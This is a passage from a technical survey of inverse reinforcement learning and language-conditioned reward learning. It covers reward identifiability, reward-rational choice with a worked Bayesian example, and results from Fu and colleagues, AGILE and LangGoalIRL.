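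Scaling is missing from this list because a demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals the reward's scale, at least in theory. With a reward of 10 at the bowl, the 12-step route was about three times as likely as the 25-step one, and with a reward of 20 it would be about nine times as likely. But this assumes that the learner knows how reliably the demonstrator picks better paths, which is measured by β in the more general formula p(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ)). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that a wrong β simply rescales the learned reward, so a learner that does not know β does not know the scale either.

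None of this matters as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate proved that, if the model of the demonstrator is correct, the learned reward there ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. But the learned reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on one step in ten. A reward of 1 for moving forward and 0 for slipping averages 0.9 per step, and so does a reward of 0 for moving forward and 9 for slipping. No demonstration on that floor can distinguish the two. On a dry floor where the wheels never slip, the second reward is always 0, and on a wetter floor it would lead the robot to seek out slippery spots.

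Skalse and Abate proved that if the transitions differ in even one state, or if only the discount differs, some reward that fits unlimited data perfectly can be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows. These are worst cases, and a learner that prefers simple rewards would probably not choose one that rewards slipping. That preference would rule out the strange reward without any help from the demonstrations.

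Training on many houses should reduce the problem. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations from several environments, because a reward that fits one by accident may not fit another. A reward that takes only images as input can also contain fewer hidden bonuses. To give the agent a bonus for each step towards the fruit bowl, it would have to calculate the distance from four pictures, which it cannot do in an unfamiliar house when the bowl is two rooms away.

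All these results assume unlimited data. With only a few demonstrations, the main ambiguity is more ordinary. For example, if someone guides the robot arm along a curved path past a laptop and towards a person, Hwang and colleagues observe that the robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. These rewards are not equivalent, because they would lead to different paths if the laptop were somewhere else, so more demonstrations would distinguish them. But demonstrations take effort to collect, and a few words such as "stay away from my laptop" could also resolve the ambiguity.

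### Many tasks fit the same words

Several sentences can describe the same trajectory. In Zhou and Small's example, the instruction behind a trip to the kitchen to do the washing-up might name the kitchen, or it might mention only the dirty dishes on the dining table. This variety makes training harder, but it is still clear what the person did. A single sentence that fits several tasks is a harder problem.

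Many arrangements satisfy "build an L-like shape from red blocks". If the speaker would be happy with any of them, nothing is missing from the instruction, and the right reward is the same for all of them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, calls this indifference and contrasts it with cases where speakers have a preference and expect the listener to infer it. If the speaker wants the L in a corner so the floor stays clear, the instruction is *under-specified*, because it leaves open something the speaker cares about.

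An instruction is *ambiguous* when its words have several readings. For example, it may be unclear whether a mirror-image L counts as "L-like", or whether the shape must use every red block. An arrangement can then satisfy one reading but not another, and a few examples of arrangements the speaker accepts could show which reading is meant. But knowing English well won't reveal that the speaker wants the L in the corner, because an L in the middle of the room satisfies every reading.

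An instruction can also be both ambiguous and incomplete, and fixing one fault can leave the other. Bahdanau and colleagues removed an ambiguity by deciding that "above" meant the next tile up, but they note that the command still doesn't specify where on the grid the two blocks should stand.

Whether an instruction is under-specified can depend on the surroundings. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and under-specification as a result of the request and its context together. "Move the cup to the bed" is clear in a house with one bed. One of Fu and colleagues' simulated houses has two beds, and their agent cannot ask which one the user means.

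*LHAW* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a request is under-specified if the agent cannot succeed without the missing information. This test suits tasks where the agent gets stuck, but it fits the L in the corner less well, because a robot can build a good L in the wrong place and stop with no sign of an error.

*AM-Bench* (2026) measured how much this matters for current AI agents by removing or blurring parts of their task descriptions. Without a clear goal, the agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with full descriptions, in part because some stopped to ask for information. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. These agents followed instructions directly and did not learn a reward. But an agent that is never given a constraint such as "keep the coffee away from my laptop"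 will usually hand over the mug and appear to have succeeded.

### Instructions and demonstrations as choices

If demonstrations leave one set of questions open and words leave another, a learner should use both, and for that it needs a common measure of what each reveals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose to treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options that lead to high reward. The probability that someone with reward r chooses option c is

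P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′.

Rewards apply to robot behaviour rather than to sentences, so a function ψ, the *grounding*, maps each option to behaviour. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and ψ leaves each path unchanged, so the formula reduces to the maximum-entropy model. For an instruction, the options are all the things the person could have said, ψ maps each sentence to the set of paths consistent with it, and r(ψ(c)) is the average return over that set. As β approaches infinity, the chosen option must be the best available, which is Ng and Russell's assumption of an optimal expert.

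A robot can infer more from an instruction if it also considers the sentences the person did not use. Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot can obey by never moving. Suppose the robot can stay put, cross by a bridge or wade, and the user can say either "do not go into the water" or "stay where you are". A user who wants the robot to cross by the bridge gives that path a return of 2 and the others 0. The sentence about water allows both the bridge and staying put, so its average return is 1, while the other sentence has a return of 0. With β = 1, this user chooses the sentence about water with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. A user who wants the robot to stay put gives that path a return of 2 and the others 0. The sentence about water still averages 1, but the other sentence now has a return of 2, so this user chooses the sentence about water with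 probability 0.27. If both wishes were equally likely at first, hearing the sentence about water makes it almost three times as likely that the user wants the robot to cross by the bridge as that they want it to stay put.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward, P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r). *Inverse Reward Design* applies the same rule, treating the designer's written reward as the choice c. If several choices are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. The scheme does not supply the grounding, so it still needs an interpreter to decide which paths are consistent with an English sentence.

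### A worked example

This example adapts the coffee mug example from Hwang and colleagues. The user wants the robot to keep its distance from one thing, which may be the laptop, the person or the table. Before it sees any evidence, the robot gives each possibility a probability of 1/3.

The user says "Stay away". Someone worried about the laptop is as likely to say this as someone worried about the table, so the three likelihoods are equal and each probability stays at 1/3.

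Next, the user guides the arm along a path that swings wide of both the laptop and the person. This path has a return of 2 if the user cares about the laptop, 2 if about the person, and 0 if about the table. The only alternative is a straight path with a return of 0 in all three cases. With β = 1, the probability of demonstrating the wide path is

- e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 under the laptop reward, and the same under the person reward;
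- e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.50 under the table reward, since neither path is better.

Multiplying each by 1/3 and dividing by the total gives 0.39 for the laptop, 0.39 for the person and 0.22 for the table. The demonstration makes the table less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a user who cared only about the table might have picked the wide path by chance. It provides no evidence for choosing between the laptop and the person.

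Then the user adds "Mind the electronics". Suppose people worried about the laptop say this 60% of the time, and people worried about the person or the table say it 5% of the time. These figures need not add to 1, since each is the chance of the same sentence under a different reward. The products are 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.234, 0.39 × 0.05 = 0.020 and 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.011, and dividing each by their total gives the last row below.

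| Probability after | Laptop | Person | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Stay away" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The demonstration | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| "Mind the electronics" | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The order of the evidence does not affect the final row. Without the demonstration, the last sentence would have given the laptop 0.86, so the words account for most of the result here.

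The robot can act on these probabilities without settling on one reward. Suppose that in a new room it can either keep clear of the laptop but pass close to the person and the table, for returns of 2, 0 and 0 under the three candidate rewards, or do the reverse, for returns of 0, 2 and 2. After the demonstration alone, the expected returns are 0.78 and 1.22, so the robot should pass close to the laptop. After "Mind the electronics" they are 1.77 and 0.23, so it should keep clear of the laptop.

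The calculation assumes a complete list of candidate rewards, which a real robot would not have. If the user actually wants the mug to stay upright, the robot will still end up 88% sure about the laptop, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the three rewards it knows. Longer lists help only up to a point, because the number of possible preferences grows quickly. Hwang and colleagues' simulated users care about five features, including the angle of the mug, and each feature can count for, against or not at all, which already gives 242 different preferences.

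The robot also needs to know how people talk. The figures 0.6 and 0.05 are invented. If the person in the scene is holding a phone, speakers worried about that person might say "Mind the electronics" 30% of the time, and the result becomes 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) fits a model of the speaker to recorded requests instead of inventing one.

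Assumptions about the demonstration matter too. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get the set of options wrong when nobody has listed them. If the user had had ten straight paths to choose from instead of one, the demonstration alone would have given 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is much stronger evidence against the table. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors about the demonstrator are harmless when data are unlimited and the environment stays the same. For a demonstrator like this one, a wrong β still leaves the policies in the right order, but any other error can change that order. To find only the best policy, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the learner assumes a perfect demonstrator, no error is harmless.

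Finally, multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the user chose the path and the words separately. But someone who has just steered the arm around the laptop may say only "Stay away" because the movement has made the rest obvious. Multiplying the two probabilities then leaves out some of what the words mean when combined with the path.

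## Learning a reward from commands paired with demonstrations

The robot with the coffee mug could consider three possible rewards because somebody had listed them. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) built a system that chooses from such a list. The system learned which reward each command meant from English commands paired with demonstrations. Because the rewards described outcomes rather than movements, the learned model also worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those in training.

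### Choosing from a hand-built list

The list consists of templates with blanks. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues use the same kind of task model for a simulated home where a robot pushes furniture between coloured rooms. One template gives a reward of 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true after the action and 0 otherwise, where ?o can be any movable object and ?r any room. In a home with a yellow chair, a blue chair and three rooms, filling in the blanks produces six reward functions. A template for going to a room produces three more. The system has to match "Take the yellow chair to the red room" to one of these nine.

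A statistical translation model treats the tests as a foreign language and translates the command into the string "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room". Only one chair passes isYellow and only one room passes isRed, so a single reward is left, and an ordinary planner finds the route.

A smaller forerunner shows how a demonstration can teach the meanings of words. Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, calculate the probability that reward Rⱼ lies behind a command and its trajectory τ as

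P(Rⱼ | command, τ) ∝ P(Rⱼ) · P(τ | Rⱼ) · Π P(w | Rⱼ), multiplied over the words w of the command.

This is the multiplication from the coffee example, except that the algorithm learns the word probabilities. It starts with random values, uses the formula to guess which reward belongs to each training pair, re-estimates the word probabilities from those guesses, and repeats the last two steps.

They trained the model on six commands, three for taking a star to the green room and three for just going there. Given the new command "Go to green room", the words were about 480 times as likely under the right reward as under the other. But for "Go with the star to green", the model wrongly favored just going there by a factor of 25. It multiplies word frequencies and ignores how the words fit together, and "go" outweighed "star". The later translation model also accounts for word positions.

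This approach requires a designer to write every template and a true-or-false test for every property that a command might mention. The tests also need the state as a list of objects with positions and colours, which a camera does not supply. The designer therefore still writes most of the interpreter that Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to avoid, and the system learns only the vocabulary. However, it needs very little data. After four commands that sent the robot to coloured rooms, it correctly interpreted "take the blue chair to the yellow room" without correction, although the room contained only one movable object. One of the researchers was the only trainer, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

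A wider range of commands was harder to interpret. In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) collected 3,047 commands from online workers, from "Go three down, four over, two up" to "Bring the chair to the blue room". A translation model similar to MacGlashan's picked the right reward for 27% of them, and a recurrent neural network for 80%. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because they left out the parts of the earlier system that rule out improbable tasks. The network also still chooses from a fixed list of rewards.

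*Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues) builds rewards from smaller pieces, so that "the largest room" becomes a search for the room with the greatest size. Besides the command, each training example needs only the states before and after the task. The learner accepts a candidate reward if its condition is false before the task and true after it. On 2,037 commands covering 23 tasks, the system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.82. People still had to write the tests for size, colour and position.

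### Replacing the list with a network

Fu and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network. One part processes the command word by word and turns it into 32 numbers. Another part turns each of the agent's four views into 32 numbers and adds the four results. The network then multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and converts the product into a reward.

The image part of the network keeps only the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the picture, so a fruit bowl has the same effect wherever it appears in the view. With a more conventional final layer, success on new commands fell from 49.7% to 38.4%. However, the input is a map that labels each pixel with one of 61 object classes, not a photograph, so the network never has to recognise a bowl by its shape and colour.

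Training repeats five steps:

1. Pick a task at random, with its house, its command and its demonstrations.
2. Calculate the current reward for every state and action in that house, and work out exactly which policy is best under it.
3. Use the floor plan to calculate how often this policy would visit each state and take each action there.
4. Compare these frequencies with the ones in the demonstrations.
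5. Adjust the network to raise the reward where the demonstrators go more often than the policy does, and to lower it where they go less often.

In symbols, the gradient of the log-likelihood for one task is

∇L(θ) = Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] · ∇r_θ(o(s), a, ℓ), summed over all states s and actions a.

- ρ_D(s, a) is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s.
- ρ_θ(s, a) is how often the best policy under the current reward does so. "Best" has its maximum-entropy meaning here, so this policy also takes slightly worse actions, only less often.
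- o(s) is the set of four images visible from state s, and ℓ is the command.
- ∇r_θ is the change in the network's weights that raises the reward for this view, action and command fastest.

The formula follows from the maximum-entropy log-likelihood, which is the average return of the demonstrations minus log Z. The derivative of the average return adds up ∇r_θ over the places the demonstrators visited. The derivative of log Z is the same sum averaged over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the model, and this average can be computed from ρ_θ.

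Suppose all ten demonstrators step up to the fruit bowl from a certain tile, but the current policy does so in only 20% of attempts. The bracket is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the update raises the reward for that step. If the policy also turns round in a corner of the hall in half of its attempts, and no demonstrator does, the bracket there is −0.5 and the update lowers the reward. The updates stop once the frequencies match everywhere. The reward function uses the same weights in every house, so raising the reward for a view with a fruit bowl also raises it for similar views in other houses.

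Steps 2 and 3 need a list of all the states, and they need the transition function to work out where each action leads without taking it. The finished reward needs neither, because its inputs are the robot's views, command and action, which are available in any house. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory with a known layout and then using the reward in unmapped places. The exact calculation also let them study the language problem separately from the difficulties of trial-and-error learning.

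The slowest part was evaluating the network at every state and action. Many of those evaluations are repeats, since moving a cup from the kitchen to the bathroom, for example, doesn't change the pictures of the living room. Storing the results for repeated views made the reward calculation 10 to 100 times faster.

### Results on new commands and in new houses

The experiment had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, about half of them navigation ("go to X") and half pick-and-place ("move X to Y"). A fixed grammar generated the commands, which mentioned 14 objects. Fu and colleagues left out directions such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" because these would give the agent the plan. Each task came with 10 demonstrations sampled from the best policy under the hidden reward. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in the same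 houses, and on 173 tasks in new houses.

| Method (success rate, %) | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial method, trial-and-error learning | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial method, exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on the true reward, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

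Regression trains the same network directly on the true reward's values. This is impossible for a task without a reward function, so regression serves as an upper limit for a network of this kind. The learned reward scores 22 points lower than regression on new tasks and 29 points lower in new houses. So part of the difficulty is inferring the reward from ten demonstrations, not only recognising rooms and objects. The adversarial baselines use a discriminator as the reward, and the one with exact planning matched the learned reward in training but did worse in new houses.

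The learned reward did far better than cloning, but it was tested with much more information. Fu and colleagues scored it by calculating the exact best policy from the floor plan of the test house. The cloned policy had only the current views, its orientation and whether it was holding the object, which are not enough to tell, from a hallway in an unfamiliar house, which door leads to the bathroom. Cloning reached only 40.3% even on its own training tasks, although it was trained on the exact probabilities of the optimal actions. The results therefore show that the network learned a reward that a planner with a map can use, but not how a robot without a map would do.

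Besides misidentifying objects and places, the learned reward was often high on pick-and-place tasks when the agent reached the destination, whether or not it put the object down. An agent told to move the cup to the bathroom could receive a high reward for standing in the bathroom with the cup in hand. This may be because the reward network, unlike the cloned policy, had no input for whether the agent was holding something.

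Fu and colleagues think the lower pick-and-place scores reflect this fault. In new houses, the learned reward reached 32.1% on pick-and-place and 39.4% on navigation. On new commands in familiar houses, however, it scored higher on pick-and-place (56.7%) than on navigation (47.8%), so the fault cannot be the main cause of failure in every setting.

### Trial and error on the learned reward

To simulate a robot in an unmapped house, Fu and colleagues replaced the exact planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. They ran it on the learned reward and on the regression reward. In some runs they added potential-based shaping, setting the potential of each state to its value under the best policy. Calculating that potential requires the floor plan, so a robot in an unfamiliar house could not use this shaping.

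| Reward and method (success rate, %) | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Learned reward, DQN alone | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Regression reward, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression reward, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Regression reward, DQN alone | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

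Without shaping, the quality of the reward hardly mattered. Even the regression reward led to success rates of only 7.5% to 9.2%, because an agent that moves at random almost never reaches the goal within 30 steps and so has nothing to learn from. This problem is not specific to learned rewards, and better exploration might solve it, as Fu and colleagues hope.

With shaping, the regression reward reached 57.5% in new houses and the reward learned by IRL reached 14.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to small spurious bumps in rewards from IRL. In one plot, for the command to move a fruit bowl to the bathroom, the reward is correctly high in the bathroom but also slightly raised around the bowl's original position. Training on demonstrations does little to remove such bumps. If the bathroom is worth 10 and a bump 0.1, an exact planner goes to the bathroom with or without the bump, so the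 visiting frequencies barely change and the gradient is close to zero. But an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach the bathroom, so it finds only the bumps and learns to stay near them.

This explanation fits the numbers, but Fu and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by smoothing the learned reward and rerunning DQN.

### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

The case for learning rewards is that the same reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can work in every house, even though the route differs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even in the same house, a slight change, such as wheels that slip more often, can make a policy useless.

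*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares how many entries policies and rewards need in a network of 1,000 junctions with 4 roads each. A policy for one destination needs an entry for each road at each junction, or 4,000 entries, so policies for every destination need 4 million. A reward that records how much drivers dislike each road needs only 4,000 entries in total, and a planner can compute the policy for each destination from it.

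The argument holds only if the learned reward is still right in the new place and the agent can find a good policy for it. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. With exact planning, Fu and colleagues' learned reward kept 54% of its training success in new houses, while cloning kept 21%. Transfer is not guaranteed, however, because a reward fitted on one floor can fail on a slipperier one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learned reward remains valid when only the starting position changes, so it still applies when the agent starts in a different room of the same house. In a different house, success depends on what the network happened to learn.

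Learned rewards have often failed the second condition. Sapora and colleagues ran a common form of IRL, in which the reward and the agent improve together in small steps, on simulated walking and hopping robots. They then discarded the agent and trained a new one from scratch on the final reward, in the same environment. The new agent should have matched the expert, but it ended with a negative score on a four-legged robot and stopped improving well below the expert's level on three other robots.

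One cause is that the final reward has adapted to an agent that is already competent. A new agent acts badly at first and ends up in situations where that reward gives poor guidance. Older methods avoid this by solving the full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, and Fu and colleagues' exact planner does the same, which may be why their reward worked well with a planner. The second cause Sapora and colleagues identify affects those methods too. Potential-based shaping cancels out of the IRL objective, so nothing in training favours a reward that is easy to learn from over an equivalent one that is hard. DQN's poor results on Fu and colleagues' reward are consistent with this.

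Sapora and colleagues repaired the reward in two stages. They first trained several reward networks on the behaviour of all past agents, averaged the networks' outputs, and occasionally restarted the agent from scratch during training. They then searched for a shaping term that made new agents learn faster, testing 64 candidates in each of 300 rounds. New agents trained on the repaired reward came much closer to the expert, and on two of the four robots they matched or exceeded the expert.

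They also tested the reward with a random action in 5% of steps, and then on robots with different limb lengths. Agents retrained on the repaired reward beat cloned policies in both tests, and the cloned policies did markedly worse when the limbs changed. This is good evidence for the transfer argument, but the shaping search takes far more practice than it saves, so it makes sense only with a simulator that takes little compute. The tasks also involved no language.

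Results are less favourable with real instructions. Zhou and Small criticise Fu and colleagues for relying on exact planning and template commands. They used 90 scanned buildings and directions written by people, averaging 29 words, and replaced the exact planner with trial-and-error learning. In new buildings, their version of Fu and colleagues' method succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for cloning. Such directions often describe the route, which makes cloning easier than it was in the simulated houses. The agents also could not practise in the new buildings, so the test measured how well their policies transferred, not how well the learned reward did.

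Zhou and Small's method, which also learns a reward, reached 35.7% in new buildings without practice there. After a million practice steps there, with no human directions or demonstrations from those buildings, it reached 49.1%. The improvement supports the claim that an agent with a learned reward can adapt on site. However, they kept adjusting the reward during this practice, so the agent was not simply reusing the old one.

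The practice is also the method's weak point. Even at one move per second, a million moves would take a physical robot more than eleven days, and each mistake could break something. Fu and colleagues' exception for places where retraining is slow or unsafe covers much of present-day robotics. Developers there often train policies by imitation so that a robot can act immediately in an unfamiliar room. The case for a learned reward is clearest when the robot already has a map of the house, because it can then plan its route without practicing first.

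## Reward models trained alongside the agent

A robot without a map has to learn by trial and error, which was difficult with the finished reward from Fu and colleagues' exact method. An alternative is to train the reward model and the agent together, using the agent's attempts as examples of what not to reward. This doesn't require a map, but once the agent improves, some of the attempts treated as failures are actually successes.

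### Learning from pictures of finished tasks

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their block-moving agents this way, using a method called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). Their expert supplies only *goal states*, which are pictures of finished tasks paired with the matching instructions, rather than trajectories. For "put a red circle above a blue square", an example is a picture of the grid with the circle on the tile above the square. The picture doesn't show how the circle got there, so the expert does not have to move the way the agent does. In principle, people could produce such examples by labelling photographs.

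The reward model is a discriminator D(s, ℓ), which takes a picture s and an instruction ℓ and outputs the probability that s is a goal state for ℓ. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent receives an instruction and acts for 30 steps on a grid of 25 tiles, where it can move, pick up a block or put one down.
2. Every state it passes through goes into a memory of 100,000 states, together with the instruction.
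3. The discriminator trains on a batch that is half goal states from the expert, labelled 1, and half states from the memory, labelled 0.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 in each state where D(s, ℓ) is above 0.5, and 0 in every other state.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these rewards.

In step 3, the discriminator minimises

A reward model D can be trained alongside the agent by minimizing the loss L = average of −log D(g, ℓ) over the expert's goal states g + average of −log(1 − D(s, ℓ)) over the agent's states s, where ℓ is the instruction. Minimizing L pushes D's output toward 1 on the expert's goal states and toward 0 on the agent's states.

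Ho and Ermon's discriminator classifies state–action pairs from a single task, while AGILE's classifies states given an instruction, so one network covers many tasks. Because AGILE's discriminator does not take actions as input, it rewards the agent for the state it reaches, whether or not the agent moves as an expert would. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a goal state, so it earns the most by reaching one quickly and staying there.

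### When success counts as failure

The labels in step 3 are correct only while the agent fails. Once it can put the red circle above the blue square, its finished grids are stored in the memory with the label 0, while the expert's pictures of the same arrangement have the label 1.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose that one particular goal state makes up a share p of the expert's examples for an instruction and a share q of the agent's states. The loss from that state is −p log D − q log(1 − D), which is smallest when

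D = p / (p + q).

The state therefore earns a reward only while it is more common among the expert's examples than among the agent's states. Suppose the expert's examples cover 20 correct arrangements equally, so that p = 0.05 for each. An agent that always builds the same arrangement in 10 steps and stays there for the other 20 has q = 0.67 for that arrangement. D falls to 0.07, and the agent gets no reward for doing the task perfectly. A real network cannot adjust D for each state separately, so lowering it for one correct arrangement also lowers it for others that look similar. The policy then gets worse, although it was following the instruction.

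Bahdanau and colleagues address this by sorting the sampled states by D before each update and discarding the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. They use only the remaining share, ρ, as negative examples, and got the best results with ρ = 25%. In the example above, two thirds of the agent's states are successes, so discarding the top 75% removes all of them if the discriminator ranks them above the rest. Discarding only the top half would leave a third of the negative examples mislabelled.

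This works only if the discriminator already ranks successes above failures, at least roughly. It also discards near misses, such as a circle one tile too far left, which would teach the discriminator the most. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore advise tuning ρ for each task. In their experiments, larger values sped up training at first, but the success rate began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps, while at 25% it held steady. Without a reward function, people have to check the results to notice such a fall.

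Żołna, Saharia, Bahdanau and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much it harms training to label an agent's successes as negative examples. They trained agents in small simulated rooms to follow instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key", and compared ordinary adversarial training with a version that removed the successes from the negative examples. They used the simulator's true reward to identify the successes but never gave it to the agent.

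| Method (success rate, %, on "put X next to Y") | About 3,900 demonstrations | About 31,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.8 | 77.9 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 26.9 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| Successes removed with the true reward | 66.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Wrong instructions as negatives | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Removing the successes more than doubled the success rate with the smallest set of demonstrations. This is good evidence that the labels were a large part of the problem, but the fix requires a true reward.

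The method in the last row doesn't need one. It pairs each of the agent's attempts with a different instruction, picked at random. An attempt that put the green ball next to the red key is almost certainly a failure at "put the blue box next to the grey ball", however good the agent has become. But if the room contains no blue box, the discriminator can reject the pair without considering what the agent did. So Żołna and colleagues add another discriminator that learns to tell complete demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short. Since it always gets the right instruction, its decision has to depend on whether the agent has finished.

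They also gave the discriminator a memory of the whole attempt, because some of their instructions require it. "Pick up a box in front of you" refers to where the agent stood at the start, so a picture of the agent holding a box cannot show whether it is the right one. AGILE therefore cannot learn such instructions from its goal states.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the agent's experience as unlabelled instead of negative. The learner assumes some share of it is successful and uses the expert's examples to correct the loss for that share. This avoids deciding which attempts succeeded, but the designer has to guess the share, which changes as the agent improves.

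### AGILE's results

Bahdanau and colleagues programmed a true reward for the 990 instructions about relative position, for comparison with AGILE. On these instructions, AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, and the best agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.9%. That agent needed an extra training task, predicting from recent states whether a reward was coming. Without this task, it learned more slowly than AGILE.

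A learned reward can outperform the true one here, possibly because it rewards the agent too readily at first. During the first 20 million steps, the discriminator's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistaken rewards gave the agent something to learn from before it could finish any task, and became rarer as the discriminator improved. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits Fu and colleagues' finding that an agent rewarded only at the goal hardly learns at all.

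The agents also did as well on the tenth of the instructions that Bahdanau and colleagues held back from training as on the rest. But the instructions were formulas in a language of 12 symbols (three colours, three shapes, five relations and the agent), and the default network was assembled from the formula, with one module for each symbol. A general-purpose network that processed the formula as a plain sequence reached 97.5%, so AGILE does not depend on a network built around the grammar.

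The method needs many examples. With 8,000 goal states the success rate was about 60%, and the best results took about 130,000, or about 130 per instruction. Training also ran for 500 million steps. Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulator that generates its own examples, but would be hard to meet on a robot.

To test whether the learned reward would remain useful when the policy failed, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. The agent's success rate on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52% because it kept trying to move them. They then froze the reward model and let the agent train in the changed grid, which raised the success rate to 69.3% without any new expert examples. The reward model was therefore still useful, though the recovery was only partial. The test also favoured AGILE, because fixing the red squares in place changed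 how the agent could reach a goal state but not what a goal state looked like.

### A task with no written reward

Nobody programmed a reward for the 36 instructions for arranging blocks into shapes, such as a line, a circle or a "snake", so they are closer to the case AGILE is meant for. AGILE trained on 100,000 of the 390 million correct end states, about 0.026%. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the system ten times, kept the run in which the agent scored highest on its own learned reward, and judged 200 attempts by eye. The agent built the right shape in 58% of them.

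This figure averages two very different results. In half of the attempts, the grid held only the four blocks that the shape needed, and the agent succeeded 92% of the time. In the other half, the grid also held four blocks of another colour in random places, and the agent succeeded 24% of the time. It usually started to build the right shape, but the extra blocks got in its way and it could not recover. This suggests that the agent often knew what to build but failed to plan around the extra blocks. Without a true reward, however, there was no direct way to measure how often the reward model was wrong.

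The team still had to write a generator, which produced the 100,000 examples by shifting, rotating, reflecting and recolouring each shape. Because it could produce every correct snake, the generator contained a definition of a snake. It was easier to write than a reward function because it did not have to recognise anything in a picture. In a real application, people would have to collect or label the pictures, so the number of examples AGILE needs would matter much more.

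### Learning from directions that people wrote

Zhou and Small took their human directions from the Room-2-Room dataset, which has 7,189 routes through scanned homes, offices, churches and hotels. Three online workers described each route, often quite differently. For one route, a worker mentions a purple wall, another green sofas, and a third a TV and a doorway. At each point, the agent gets a panoramic picture and either chooses one of up to 13 neighbouring points or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the route.

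Their method, LangGoalIRL, learns from whole routes. It extends *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu and two other colleagues introduced in 2018 as a way to do maximum-entropy IRL without calculating Z, the sum over every possible trajectory. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s, ℓ))

Here π(a|s, ℓ) is the probability that the agent's current policy assigns to the action. This is known, so the network only has to learn f. Suppose the demonstrators and the agent reach a certain doorway equally often, but the demonstrators turn right 80% of the time and the agent 20%. The best possible D for turning right is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, which the formula gives when exp(f) = 0.8. Later the agent improves and turns right half of the time. The best D is now 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62, but exp(f) is still 0.8. An ordinary discriminator's output drifts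 towards 0.5 as the agent catches up with the demonstrators, until it contains no information about the task. Here the policy's probability accounts for the drift, and f settles on a stable value.

That value is not yet a reward. Turning right at the doorway may be good only because of where it leads, so Zhou and Small split f into two parts:

f = g(s, a, ℓ) + γh(s′, ℓ) − h(s, ℓ)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. They are meant to reward getting closer to the destination, leaving g as the reward the agent trains on. However, in these buildings an action from a given place always leads to the same next place, and g takes the action as an input, so g could reward progress itself while h stayed at zero.

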